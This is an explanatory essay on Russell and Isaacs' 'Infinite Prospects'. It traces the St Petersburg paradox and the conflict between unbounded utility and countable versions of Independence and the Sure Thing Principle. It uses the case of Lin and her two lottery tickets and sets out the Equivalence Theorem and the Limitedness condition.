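# Russell and Isaacs' "Infinite Prospects": the conflict between unbounded value and rational choice

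## The problem before 2020: gambles worth more than any prize they can pay

Decision theory studies how a rational person should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard rule, expected utility theory, works well when each option has finitely many possible outcomes, but runs into trouble with gambles that have infinitely many possible outcomes and no limit on how good those outcomes get. In *Infinite Prospects* (2020; published in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research in 2021), the philosophers Russell and Isaacs argue that the trouble reaches the theory's foundations. Preferences with no limit on how fast value can grow conflict with principles that support expected utility theory in ordinary cases, once those principles are extended to infinitely many possibilities. Much of the material for the argument is old, and some of it goes back to a letter of 1713.

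### Utility and the rules of choice

An outcome is one way things may turn out, with no uncertainty about its value. A prospect, or gamble, is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. Most of what people loosely call results are prospects. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage gives the example of a man choosing between a sedan and a convertible. The convertible is a prospect even if he is sure to own it, because its value to him depends on whether he ever gets his long holiday somewhere warm.

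Utility is a number that measures how much an outcome counts in a gamble. On Goodsell's (2023) account in *Unbounded Utility*, an outcome of utility 6 matters twice as much as one of utility 3, because a 1/4 chance of the first adds as much to a prospect as a 1/2 chance of the second (with an outcome of utility 0 filling the remaining probability in both cases). The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The expected utility of a prospect is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A gamble that yields utility 8 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/2 and −4 with probability 1/4 has an expected utility of 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so expected utility theory ranks it equal to a sure outcome of utility 2.

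The case for ranking gambles this way rests on simpler rules that most people find hard to reject. Under the simplest of these, dominance, one prospect is better than another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and may turn out better.

A second rule, Independence, comes from the theory John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If B is better than A, then for any probability *p* above zero, a gamble that gives B with probability *p* and otherwise some third thing C is better than one that gives A with probability *p* and otherwise C. The converse also holds. For example, someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris should also prefer a raffle ticket for Rome to one for Paris with the same chance of winning. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, spells out an equivalent version for mixtures with any finite number of parts.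 If each part is replaced with something at least as good, the new mixture is at least as good as the old one, and it is strictly better if some part with positive probability has strictly improved.

Savage's own version is the Sure Thing Principle. A businessman is thinking of buying a piece of property and considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. So he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that finds "such ready acceptance", except perhaps the assumption that preferences form a simple ordering.

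The principle has a weaker condition than dominance. The businessman's purchase is still a gamble under either president, and he only needs to prefer that gamble in each case. Savage stated the principle for two cases and extended it by induction to any finite number. This kind of induction does not extend to infinitely many cases, so his theorem does not cover questions with infinitely many possible answers.

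### The St Petersburg gamble

In September 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort about a dice game with rapidly growing prizes. Montmort replied that such problems had no difficulty in them, and did not do the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* follows the correspondence to 1728, when Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin. In the form now standard, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss *n*. The expected winnings are

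1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and this sum passes every finite number.

We can reach the same conclusion without adding up an infinite series. Suppose a shortened game pays nothing if heads has not come up by toss *n*. It has finitely many outcomes and an expectation of exactly *n* dollars. The full game always pays at least as much as the shortened one and may pay more, so by dominance it is worth more than *n* dollars. Since this holds for every *n*, a person who values money in proportion to its amount must rank the gamble above any finite sum, including every prize it can pay.

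Hardly anyone would pay much to play. Savage calculates that a player who pays $128 has a 1 in 64 chance of at least breaking even and otherwise loses at least $64.

Cramer thought that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. To him, twenty million coins were worth no more than ten million, and a ceiling like that makes the expectation finite. He added that value could instead keep growing as the square root of the amount, in which case his version of the game, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, is worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, proposed the logarithm instead in a 1738 paper. It was printed in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the puzzle its name.

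Of these proposals, only the ceiling works in general. The square root and the logarithm slow the growth of value but don't stop it, so faster-growing prizes bring the problem back. Suppose utility is the base-2 logarithm of the sum won, and the prize for first heads on toss *n* is 2 raised to the power 2^n dollars. That prize has utility 2^n and probability 1/2^n, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expected utility, which is again infinite. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that whenever utility has no upper limit, there are outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a gamble over those outcomes recreates the problem. Diminishing returns don't prevent this, because utility already accounts for them. The prizes could also be something other than money, such as years of happy life.

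Savage thought logarithmic utility was absurd for extreme amounts of money. A man worth a million dollars with logarithmic utility would be indifferent between keeping his fortune and tossing a fair coin that would leave him with either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million. Savage agreed with Cramer that the utility of cash must be bounded, at least from above.

Some people dismiss the game as impossible. Richard Jeffrey, another founder of modern decision theory, called anyone who offers it a liar, since no bank could cover the prizes. But as Goodsell points out, the player doesn't need a guarantee of payment. The expectation still diverges if the chance that the bank pays falls slowly enough as the prizes grow, and Jeffrey gave no reason to think it falls faster.

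### Unbounded is not infinite

Every prize in the St Petersburg gamble has finite utility, but the gamble requires utility to be unbounded. Unbounded utility differs from infinite utility in the order of two quantifiers. Utility is unbounded (above) when, *for every* positive probability, however small, *there is* an outcome of finite utility such that this chance of it is better than a fixed lesser good for sure. A smaller probability may require a better outcome. Utility is infinite when *there is* a single outcome such that *every* positive chance of it is better than the lesser good. Pascal held that salvation is such an outcome.

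The Archimedean Axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory, rules out one prospect being infinitely better than another, relative to a baseline. It does not limit how large finite utilities can be. Writers on the paradox often confuse ruling out infinite value with bounding utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, a close relative of the Archimedean one, keeps any object from having infinite value, and infers that utility must be bounded. This does not follow, because utilities can all be finite and still have no upper bound. Russell points to orderings of gambles, including gambles with infinitely many outcomes, that satisfy Independence and have unbounded real-valued utilities. A bound on utility has to come from some further principle about infinite gambles.

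The economist Robert Aumann objected that if utility is unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there must be some prize so good that a gamble with that chance of winning it, and otherwise something much worse, beats a long and happy life. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* points out that this objection does not apply to infinite utility. If a long and happy life is itself infinitely good, and nothing is better, no such prize exists.

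### What the axioms already implied

In 1954, Savage thought that, "theological questions aside", utility is bounded. But he chose not to make this a postulate. Statisticians like to use penalties that grow as the square of an error, which have no limit, and he did not want his theory to contradict a useful approximation. He only advised caution with unbounded utility.

Savage's postulates had already excluded unbounded utility. He and Peter Fishburn discovered this "to my surprise", as Savage put it in a footnote to the 1972 edition. His seventh postulate shows why the two conflict. It includes the rule that an option is at least as good as another if it is at least as good as every outcome the other could have. This rule can conflict with dominance if utility is unbounded. An example is the St Petersburg gamble, with prizes in units of utility, and a copy that pays one unit less on every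 sequence of tosses. The copy is still worth more than any finite prize, so it is better than every prize the original can pay. The postulate therefore ranks the copy at least as high as the original, while dominance ranks it lower because it always pays less.

*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound on utility to two features of Savage's framework. The possible states of the world divide into infinitely many events that each have positive probability, and the agent has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. If utility is unbounded, one can construct a St Petersburg gamble inside the theory by assigning better and better outcomes to less and less likely events.

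One response is to restrict the set of options. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave axioms that allow unbounded utility and cover some gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but every gamble they cover has a finite expected utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, showed that utility can be unbounded if we relax only Savage's requirement of a complete ranking of all acts. Both results are useful for the well-behaved gambles of ordinary statistics, but neither gives any guidance to a person who holds a St Petersburg ticket.

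David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick published a sharper result in the same year as Savage's book. They considered a countable form of Independence, on which improving the parts of a finite or countably infinite mixture improves the whole. As Russell reports their result, given the Archimedean Axiom, this principle is equivalent to having bounded, real-valued utilities. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, every infinite gamble has a definite expected utility, and the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts, so raising a part raises the average. Conversely, unbounded utilities permit St Petersburg gambles, which violate the countable principle. The conflict was therefore in print by 1954, though in a form that tied it to the Archimedean Axiom and made bounded utility look like the only way to satisfy the principle.

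### Tickets that are each better than the other

Philosophers also reached the conflict through the two-envelope paradox. Barry Nalebuff discussed it in 1989, John Broome gave a version with explicit probabilities in 1995, and David Chalmers connected it with the St Petersburg game in 2002. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, published in *Mind* in 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne turn Broome's case into a story about lottery tickets.

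Ticket A is worth $1 with probability 1/8 and $2 with probability 7/32. After that, each prize is double the one before and 3/4 as likely. Since the prizes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, A's expected value is infinite. If A is worth $1, ticket B is worth $2. Otherwise B is worth double A with probability 3/7 and half of A with probability 4/7. If A is worth $8, for example, B is worth $16 or $4, which averages about $9.14. Whatever A is worth, B is worth more on average by over one cent, so a buyer who values dollars linearly pays a one-cent fee to swap A for B.

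But the probabilities are symmetrical, so given any particular value of B, the expected value of A is higher. The buyer therefore pays another cent to swap back and ends up with the original ticket, two cents poorer. This could not happen if the expectations were finite, because each ticket's overall expectation would then be the average of its conditional expectations, and A and B cannot each have a higher overall expectation than the other.

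Broome, Chalmers and others located the fault in the step from conditional to unconditional expectations. Arntzenius and colleagues drew a broader lesson, partly from cases that involve no chance. In one, a man in Purgatory is offered two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts. At the end of that day he gets the same offer again, with the days in Heaven he has earned carried over, and so on without end. Each deal is good, but if he takes them all he spends eternity in Hell. They concluded that in infinite cases "rationality does not require one to choose one's dominant options". They argued that the buyer in the ticket case reasons soundly at each step and loses money only because he cannot bind his later self.

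This was also a defence of unbounded utility. Philosophers often treat vulnerability to a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable alone but together guarantee a loss, as a sign of irrationality. If Dutch book arguments have no force in infinite cases, the ticket story does not count against people who set no limit on value. Arntzenius and colleagues called a ban on unbounded utility a "craven line of retreat", and Vann McGee had already argued in 1999 that a bound would be unreasonable. Russell and Isaacs would later reply that the argument about binding one's later self is not specific to infinite cases.

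Others tried to rank the difficult gambles. In 2004 Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game, in which a coin is tossed until it first lands heads, on toss *n*. The player gains 2^n/*n* units of utility if *n* is odd and loses 2^n/*n* if it is even. The game's expectation is the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69 in that order. Reordering the terms can make the sum any number, although reordering the list of payoffs does not change the game. In 2008 Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two gambles by taking the difference between their payoffs in each case and averaging those differences. By this method, a St Petersburg game with one extra unit in every prize is better than the original by exactly one unit, whereas the usual calculation gives both games an infinite expectation.

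Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane found that any coherent price for the St Petersburg gamble, in the sense of the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, has to be infinite. In 2009 they proved, given a few further assumptions that look modest, that unbounded utility is incompatible with the standard idea that a gamble's value depends only on the probabilities of its outcomes. With unbounded utility, two tickets with identical odds and prizes could therefore differ in value.

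Most of this work assumed that expected utility theory was correct for gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, then looked for a reasonable way to extend it to gambles with infinitely many, such as the St Petersburg gamble and the Pasadena game. Russell and Isaacs describe this as the prevailing method when they wrote in 2020.

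## The 2020–21 argument: why unlimited value breaks the countable principle

Russell and Isaacs make their case through an imaginary person called Lin. She values money linearly, so doubling any amount doubles its value to her. Her utility therefore has no upper bound, but it is finite for every amount of money. She ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected value in dollars, and she respects dominance even when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes.

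### No fair price

Lin finds a ticket for the St Petersburg game on eBay and has to decide how much to bid. The ticket is better than every shortened version of the game, so it is worth more to her than any finite sum of money. But it is certain to pay only a finite sum. If she traded away something worth more than every finite sum, such as a priceless painting or true love, she would be sure to end up worse off, so by dominance that price is too high. Any price whose value is certain is therefore either too low or too high, and only another gamble, such as a second St Petersburg ticket, could be a fair exchange.

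Ordinary gambles can also lack a price, but only because the right outcome is missing. To Lin, a bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six is worth a sixth of a dollar, and no coin has that value. If we added such a coin to the possible outcomes, it would be the bet's fair price. No outcome we could add would be a fair price for the St Petersburg ticket. Lin's preferences therefore violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Extended Outcome Principle, the principle that we can add outcomes until every gamble is worth exactly as much as some outcome, while dominance and the usual rules for finite gambles still apply.

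This is a problem for theories that measure utility with new kinds of infinite number. There is good reason to want more than one infinite value. With only one, a coin toss between infinite utility and 10,000 has the same expected utility as a toss between infinite utility and −10,000. Chen and Rubio use this example in *Surreal Decisions* (2021, first published in 2018), and they turn to the surreal numbers, which include many different infinite values. But Lin's reasoning applies to any kind of number. Suppose that some utility *u* measured the value of her ticket. A sure outcome with utility *u* would be exactly as good as the ticket, and so better than every finite sum. But then it would be better than every prize the ticket can pay, and so by dominance better than the ticket, which contradicts the claim that the two are equally good.

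Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) runs into the same difficulty. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which add infinite and infinitely small numbers to the real numbers. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … then equals an infinite number, ω, and doubling every prize in the St Petersburg game raises its expectation from ω to 2ω. This improves on calling both games infinite. But a sure outcome of utility ω would be better than every prize in the original game, even though the game's own value is also ω. Ord's numbers can still help to rank gambles whose prizes are all finite, but they cannot also measure the value of sure outcomes if dominance is to hold for those outcomes too.

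So far this is a problem for some decision theorists but not for Lin, who can compare the ticket with everything else she might have even if no number expresses its value.

### The ticket swap

Lin wins the auction despite a low bid. She then sees an advertisement from someone in Long Beach who wants to swap one St Petersburg ticket for another and will add $100. Lin's ticket (A) and the stranger's (B) depend on different coins. The round trip costs $50, so if she goes and trades she will have B plus $50, which she prefers to A. She makes the trip, but on the doorstep she checks her phone and sees that B's first heads came on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16 and the offer amounts to $116. She doesn't yet know what A will pay, so A is still worth more to her than any finite sum. She therefore keeps A and goes home, having spent $50 on the trip.

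Lin would have turned back even if B had paid a million dollars, so her loss was not due to bad luck. She had three strategies. She could have stayed at home and kept A, or gone and traded, which would have left her with B plus $50. Instead, she acted on her preferences at each step and ended up with A minus $50, which is certain to be worse than A.

The story works without the assumption it seems to make, that A and B are equally good because they have the same odds and prizes. That assumption would be risky, since Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had shown that unbounded utility can require preferring one such ticket to another. Russell and Isaacs instead rely on completeness, the axiom that of any two options at least one is at least as good as the other. If Lin doesn't prefer B plus $50 to A, then A is at least as good as B plus $50. A plus $50 is then better than B, and the story works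 with the tickets swapped.

Lin could also foresee her change of mind and stay at home. That would save her here, but a footnote in the paper describes a variant in which foresight costs her money. In this variant, the stranger will come to her unless she pays $50 to avoid the meeting. If they meet, she will first learn what A pays, and can then trade A for B if she adds $100. She knows that she will trade, because A will turn out to be worth some finite sum and B will look better than that sum plus $100. She would then have B minus $100, which she now likes less than A minus $50. So she pays $50 to avoid learning what A pays, even though she could have met the stranger, kept A and saved her money.

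Resolute choice would prevent both losses. A resolute person settles on a plan at the start and carries it out even when it no longer looks best. On the doorstep, Lin would hand over A for $116 even though she prefers A to any finite sum. Russell and Isaacs regard this as "giving up", because Lin would use decision theory only to choose a plan and ignore it from then on.

### Two ways of dividing the cases

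Lin's preferences given each possible result do not fit her preferences before she knows the result. Earlier writers had described this as a mismatch between conditional and unconditional expected utilities. Russell and Isaacs think that is nearly right, but the St Petersburg ticket has no expected utility, even in a very general sense, so they state the problem using only preferences.

Russell and Isaacs' Countable Sure Thing Principle applies to any list of mutually exclusive possibilities that each have positive probability and together cover every case. The list may be finite or countably infinite (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). If B is at least as good as A given each possibility on the list, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one of them, then B is strictly better overall. Under the usual background assumptions, the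 principle restricted to finite lists is equivalent to Savage's Sure Thing Principle.

To show that Lin violates the countable principle, we first divide the cases by when A's coin first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, A is worth 2^n dollars and B is still an unresolved St Petersburg ticket, so Lin prefers B. Since this is true for every n, the countable principle implies that B is better than A.

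We can also divide the same cases by B's result. Given any one result, B is worth a finite sum and A is the untouched ticket, so she prefers A. By the countable principle, A is better than B.

She can't strictly prefer each ticket to the other, so she must violate the principle. The countable principle produces this contradiction because, like Savage's, it also applies when one option remains uncertain in every possibility. Dominance alone does not, because neither ticket is sure to pay at least as much as the other.

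### A gamble better than itself

Russell and Isaacs also give a version that needs only one ticket. In this version, a prospect is just an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, and mixtures, which are gambles whose prizes may themselves be gambles, replace lists of possibilities. Countable Independence extends the rule for finite mixtures to countably infinite ones. If every part of a mixture is at least as good as before, so is the whole, and the whole is strictly better if some part with positive probability is strictly better.

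A prospect is improper if it is strictly better than all its possible outcomes, or strictly worse than all of them. Suppose X is strictly better than all its possible outcomes x₁, x₂, x₃, …, which have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, …. The contradiction follows in three steps.

1. X is a mixture of its own outcomes: p₁ of x₁, p₂ of x₂, and so on.
2. X is also a mixture of copies of itself: p₁ of X, p₂ of X, and so on. The probabilities sum to one, so this mixture just gives X for certain.
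3. X is better than each of x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. By Countable Independence, the second mixture is better than the first. But both are X, so X is better than X.

For the St Petersburg game, this means replacing every cash prize with a new ticket to the game. Lin regards each replacement as an improvement, yet the result is the gamble she started with. The same proof works for prospects that are worse than all their outcomes. If a gamble has finitely many possible outcomes, ordinary Independence is enough for the proof, so no such gamble can be better than its best prize.

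The same problem arises for any endless sequence of outcomes, monetary or not, in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. Suppose a gamble gives the *n*th outcome probability 1/2^n. The outcome *k* places after the *n*th is at least 2^k times as good and has probability 1/2^(n+k), so it adds at least 1/2^n of the *n*th outcome's value to the gamble. The first 2^n of these later outcomes together add at least the full value of the *n*th, and infinitely many more remain, so by dominance the gamble is strictly better than the *n*th outcome. Since this holds for every *n*, the gamble is better than every one of its outcomes, which makes it improper. Countable Independence therefore implies Limitedness, the condition that no such sequence exists.

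The arguments use slightly different assumptions. Most of them assume transitivity, the axiom that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

| Argument | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| The ticket has no fair price | Expected value for finite gambles; dominance for infinite ones; transitivity |
| Lin loses $50 in the swap | Expected value for finite gambles; dominance; transitivity; completeness; new information moves Lin to the preferences she already had conditional on it |
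| Each ticket is better than the other | Expected value for finite gambles; dominance; transitivity; two independent tickets; the Countable Sure Thing Principle |
| An improper prospect is better than itself | Countable Independence; preferences that cover countable mixtures and depend only on the probabilities of outcomes |

Russell and Isaacs assume completeness throughout, but Lin would face the contradiction even without it. Given any result for A she definitely prefers B, and given any result for B she definitely prefers A. These preferences are enough to produce the contradiction. Completeness matters more for the general claim about improper prospects, where it ensures that if no possible outcome is at least as good as X, then X is better than all of them. Without completeness, X could be incomparable with some of them.

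### From finitely many cases to infinitely many

A defender of Lin can accept all this and still reject the countable principle, because Savage's principle is about finite lists, and much that holds for finite lists fails for infinite ones. Russell and Isaacs reply that some of the best reasons for the finite principle do not depend on the length of the list.

One of these reasons is that the finite principle protects people from dominated strategies. In suitably idealised situations, someone who satisfies the principle never ends up with a strategy that is sure to do worse than another available one, while someone who violates it sometimes does. Lin's trip to Long Beach is the same kind of case, except that the question she learns the answer to has infinitely many possible answers. Such questions are ordinary. Before you look out of the window, for example, you have no finite list of everything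 that might be outside.

Some philosophers deny that ending up with a dominated strategy is a fault. According to time-slice rationality, the rules of reason apply to a person at a single moment, not to sequences of choices. Lin at home and Lin on the doorstep are then like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still do badly together. Russell and Isaacs answer that this view equally undermines the argument for the finite principle. They also doubt that the argument needs rules that apply across time, because they are concerned with which choices a person endorses now, including choices in situations she may never face.

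Russell and Isaacs find two separate arguments in the paper by Arntzenius and colleagues, who argued that infinite cases are different. The first comes from a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Whatever else she takes, she does better to take piece 1 as well, since one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she loses the Garden. Rationality can't require her to avoid every dominated plan, because each of her plans is worse than some other. Lin's case is different because she has three strategies, and neither of the other two dominates staying at home.

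Their second argument, which uses a two-round version of their lottery-ticket story, does apply to Lin. The player learns A's value before she decides whether to pay for the first swap, then forgets it and learns B's value before the second. If she pays both times, she still loses two cents. Arntzenius and colleagues again blamed the loss only on her inability to bind her later self. Russell and Isaacs point out that this is the time-slice view again, and that if it excuses the player, it also excuses people who violate the finite principle.

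The value of information gives a different kind of reason. According to Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, a person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, notes that Janina Hosiasson had already proved this in 1931, and gives an example to show that it is not obvious. In it, you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so you would stay in. If you learn that it is not raining, going out averages 10, so you go. If it turns out to be windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have got without looking. But before you look, you have a 2/3 chance of learning that it is dry and expecting 10, and a 1/3 chance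 of learning that it is wet and getting 8. That averages about 9.3, so it is still better to look.

By the Sure Thing Principle, you should prefer to look before choosing, because whatever you learn, you will think your new choice at least as good as the one you would have made without looking. If the question has infinitely many possible answers, this reasoning needs the countable principle. Lin would rather commit herself to trading for B plus $50 than choose after learning B's result, so this information has negative value for her.

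Good's theorem has exceptions. Pettigrew describes four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4 around a circle, where your evidence rules out only the state opposite the true one. You may bet on odd or even, winning 4 if you are right and losing 6 if you are wrong. If the true state is 2, your evidence leaves 1, 2 and 3, so you bet on odd and lose. You lose in the same way in every other state. Avoiding such evidence is reasonable because the possible pieces of evidence overlap. This exception doesn't help Lin, since the possible results of B's coin do not overlap.

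In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow offer Lin more support. They argue that the theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking first is rational only as a way to do that. Lin keeps A whatever B's result is, so by this test she has no reason to look. But the test does not explain why every possible answer should reverse a preference she held before she knew any of them.

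That reversal is also a case of foreseeable regret. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes a rule, named after Edith Piaf, that a rational person cannot foresee that she will regret her decision. He imagines someone who pays ten cents today to change her order for the day after tomorrow from orange juice to coffee, knowing that tomorrow she will pay ten cents to change it back. Lin breaks the rule if she commits to trading, because she will wish she had kept A whatever the result of B.

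Pruss (2023), in *Avoiding regrets*, reports a suggestion from Clare Pruss that only final regrets should count. A volunteer may know that she will regret a tedious job while she is doing it, and still be right to sign up. On this version Lin's commitment looks better, because once both coins have landed she will regret the trade only if A has paid over $50 more than B, which is far from certain. But the change also weakens the case for the finite principle. If the businessman refuses to buy, he may regret it when he hears who won the election, then be glad he refused when the property loses its value.

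Arntzenius supports his rule with another case. A friend who shares your beliefs and values learns something more, but may tell you only what to do. Surely you should follow the advice. If Lin's friend sees B's result, Lin knows without asking that he will advise her to keep A. A second friend, who sees A's result, will advise her to take B. Each friend shares Lin's values and knows more than she does, but she can't follow both.

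Arntzenius may not have meant his rule to cover Lin. In a footnote he sets aside problems "having to do with infinity" and refers to his earlier paper with Elga and Hawthorne. So the extension to infinite cases is Russell and Isaacs' own. It is a natural one, since the story of the friend doesn't depend on how many things he might have learned. Still, someone who already thinks infinite cases are special could take the two conflicting friends as evidence that deference has limits.

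Russell and Isaacs expect some other arguments for the finite principle to extend to the countable one, but they are less sure about arguments from long-run results, or from Dutch books in which someone accepts all the bets at once. McGee's infinite series of bets on when a coin first lands tails illustrates the difficulty. The first bet wins $3 if the first tails comes on toss 1. The second loses $4 in that case and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2, the third loses $10 in that case and wins $21 if it comes on toss 3, and so on. Each bet has a positive expected value, but anyone who takes them all is sure to lose a dollar. Arntzenius and colleagues concluded that approving of each bet does not commit a person to approving of the whole infinite package. That is a plausible answer to McGee, but it doesn't apply to Lin, who faced only a single trade.

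The argument therefore has most force against people who accept the finite principle on the grounds that it prevents dominated strategies and makes free information welcome. It is not aimed at Lara Buchak and others who reject that principle. Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and gives up the countable principle, a position he develops in *Decision theory unbound* (2024). Anyone who does the same but accepts the finite principle needs a reason for accepting the finite principle that does not apply equally to Lin on the doorstep.

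## What can be kept: limited infinite values, or unbounded value without the countable principle

Philosophers have often responded to the St Petersburg gamble by requiring utility to be bounded. James M. Joyce, for example, argued in 1999 that unbounded utility gives some gambles infinite utility, and that infinite utility conflicts with dominance. Russell and Isaacs reply that this conflict arises only if there is a single positive infinite value, so that a small chance of an infinite good counts for as much as the good itself. They find that Countable Independence allows some infinite values.

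### A limit that leaves room for infinite value

We need a baseline, such as staying at home, to say that one thing is twice as good as another. A trip to the aquarium is then at least twice as good as a trip to the park if a coin toss between the aquarium and home is at least as good as a sure trip to the park. In general, Y is at least twice as good as X relative to Z if X is better than Z and the even gamble ½Y + ½Z is at least as good as X. The aquarium is infinitely better than the park if any chance of the aquarium, however small, with staying home as the alternative outcome, is better than a sure trip to the park.

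Limitedness rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good, or each at least twice as bad, as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. It allows sequences that shrink towards the baseline, with each prospect half as good as the one before.

Russell and Isaacs illustrate the condition with Maggie, for whom the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, and the park is better than home. Each of her gambles is a pair (q, p), where q is the probability of the aquarium and p the probability of the park. She compares q first and looks at p only to break ties. So she prefers a one-in-a-million chance of the aquarium to a guaranteed trip to the park. No ordinary utility function fits her preferences, because the aquarium's utility would have to exceed every multiple of the park's.

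Maggie still satisfies Limitedness. Suppose she starts with a 1% chance of the park, and we keep offering her something at least twice as good, relative to home. We can double the chance of the park six times, to 64%, but doubling it again would take it past 100%. After that we have to offer some chance of the aquarium, and we can double that only finitely many times too.

She would violate Limitedness if there were also something infinitely better than the aquarium, something infinitely better than that, and so on without end. If a gamble gives each of these outcomes some positive probability, then for each outcome, the gamble's chance of the next one up is already worth more than having that outcome for sure. The gamble is therefore better than every outcome it can yield, which makes it improper. This holds for any positive probabilities, whereas in the St Petersburg game the probabilities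 must not shrink too fast compared with the prizes.

Limitedness has to cover gambles as well as outcomes. Suppose every outcome has two scores, x and 1/x, where x is above 0 and at most 1, and the first score always takes priority. No sequence of outcomes can keep doubling in value, because the first score cannot keep doubling. But a series of gambles can keep the average first score at 1/2 while the average second score grows. A 2/3 chance of (1/4, 4) and a 1/3 chance of (1, 1) averages (1/2, 3). A 4/7 chance of (1/8, 8) and a 3/7 chance of (1, 1) averages (1/2, 5), and the next two gambles average 9 and 17 on the second score. These averages exceed the second score of the sure outcome (1/2, 2) by 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, so each gamble's advantage over that outcome is more than twice the previous gamble's.

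### Four ways to state the same condition

Russell and Isaacs' main result, the Equivalence Theorem, applies to any complete and transitive ranking of prospects. It holds that the following four statements are equivalent:

1. The ranking satisfies Countable Independence.
2. The ranking satisfies the Extended Outcome Principle.
3. The ranking satisfies Limitedness and the ordinary Independence rule for finite mixtures.
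4. Sequences of real numbers between −1 and 1, compared in order of priority, represent the ranking.

The missing fair price and the conflict with Countable Independence are therefore two signs of the same problem. Anyone whose ranking satisfies Countable Independence can add outcomes until every gamble has a fair price. The proof uses the gambles themselves as the added outcomes and ranks a gamble over gambles by the single gamble it reduces to. Countable Independence ensures that dominance still holds for the enlarged set of outcomes.

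The fourth statement comes from a theorem that Russell proved separately. In Maggie's case the sequences have two places. The aquarium is (1, 0), the park is (0, 1) and home is (0, 0). To evaluate a gamble, we average the numbers in the first place, weighted by probability, then those in the second place, and so on. The better of two gambles has the higher average at the first place where their averages differ. Since every number lies between −1 and 1, these averages always exist, even for gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

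Russell builds the sequences one place at a time, starting from the differences in value between gambles. Limitedness guarantees a unit large enough to measure all of these differences with real numbers. Differences infinitely small compared with this unit get zero. He then finds a smaller unit for those differences and repeats the process until none are left. Some rankings need more places than the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can label, so Russell numbers the places with ordinals, which continue after all the counting numbers.

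Any collection of ordinals has a first member, so two different sequences always have a first place where they differ. Levels of value can therefore descend forever but cannot ascend forever. A person may give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on without end. But she may not give every day's happiness absolute priority over the previous day's, because then no day would be the most important.

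Russell and Isaacs find this asymmetry surprising, writing that "this strange place is where the argument leads," and they don't try to make it intuitive.

### The Snickers bar and Methuselah

Vann McGee thought it unreasonable to require utility to be bounded. If it is bounded, he argued, you should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided those years start far enough in the future. The total value of your happy years stays below the bound, so the value that each further thousand years adds must shrink towards zero. McGee assumed that the Snickers bar adds the same utility however long you will be happy, so it eventually adds more than the next thousand years would.

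Infinite levels of value don't help here. The numbers at each level are bounded, and the levels can't ascend forever, so longer lives can't keep moving up to higher ones.

Another case, from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, doesn't need McGee's assumption. Methuselah would prefer any positive chance of extra life, however small, to a certain dollar if the number of extra years were large enough. The case assumes that no finite extension of his life is infinitely better than a dollar, because otherwise Maggie's kind of ranking could accommodate his preferences. They seem perfectly coherent but violate Limitedness.

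Russell and Isaacs agree that the Snickers trade seems weird and that Methuselah seems fine. They are moved even more by similar cases about saving large numbers of people. Goodsell describes one. Suppose the value of happy lives has a ceiling, and *n* happy lives come very close to it. If a coin lands heads, only one person will ever live, and will be happy. If it lands tails, 100*n* people will be born, but all except *n* will die painlessly as babies. You can either give the lone person a chocolate bar if the coin lands heads, or ensure that all the babies survive and live happily if it lands tails. The other 99*n* happy lives would therefore add almost no value, so expected utility favours the chocolate, a judgement Goodsell calls ridiculous.

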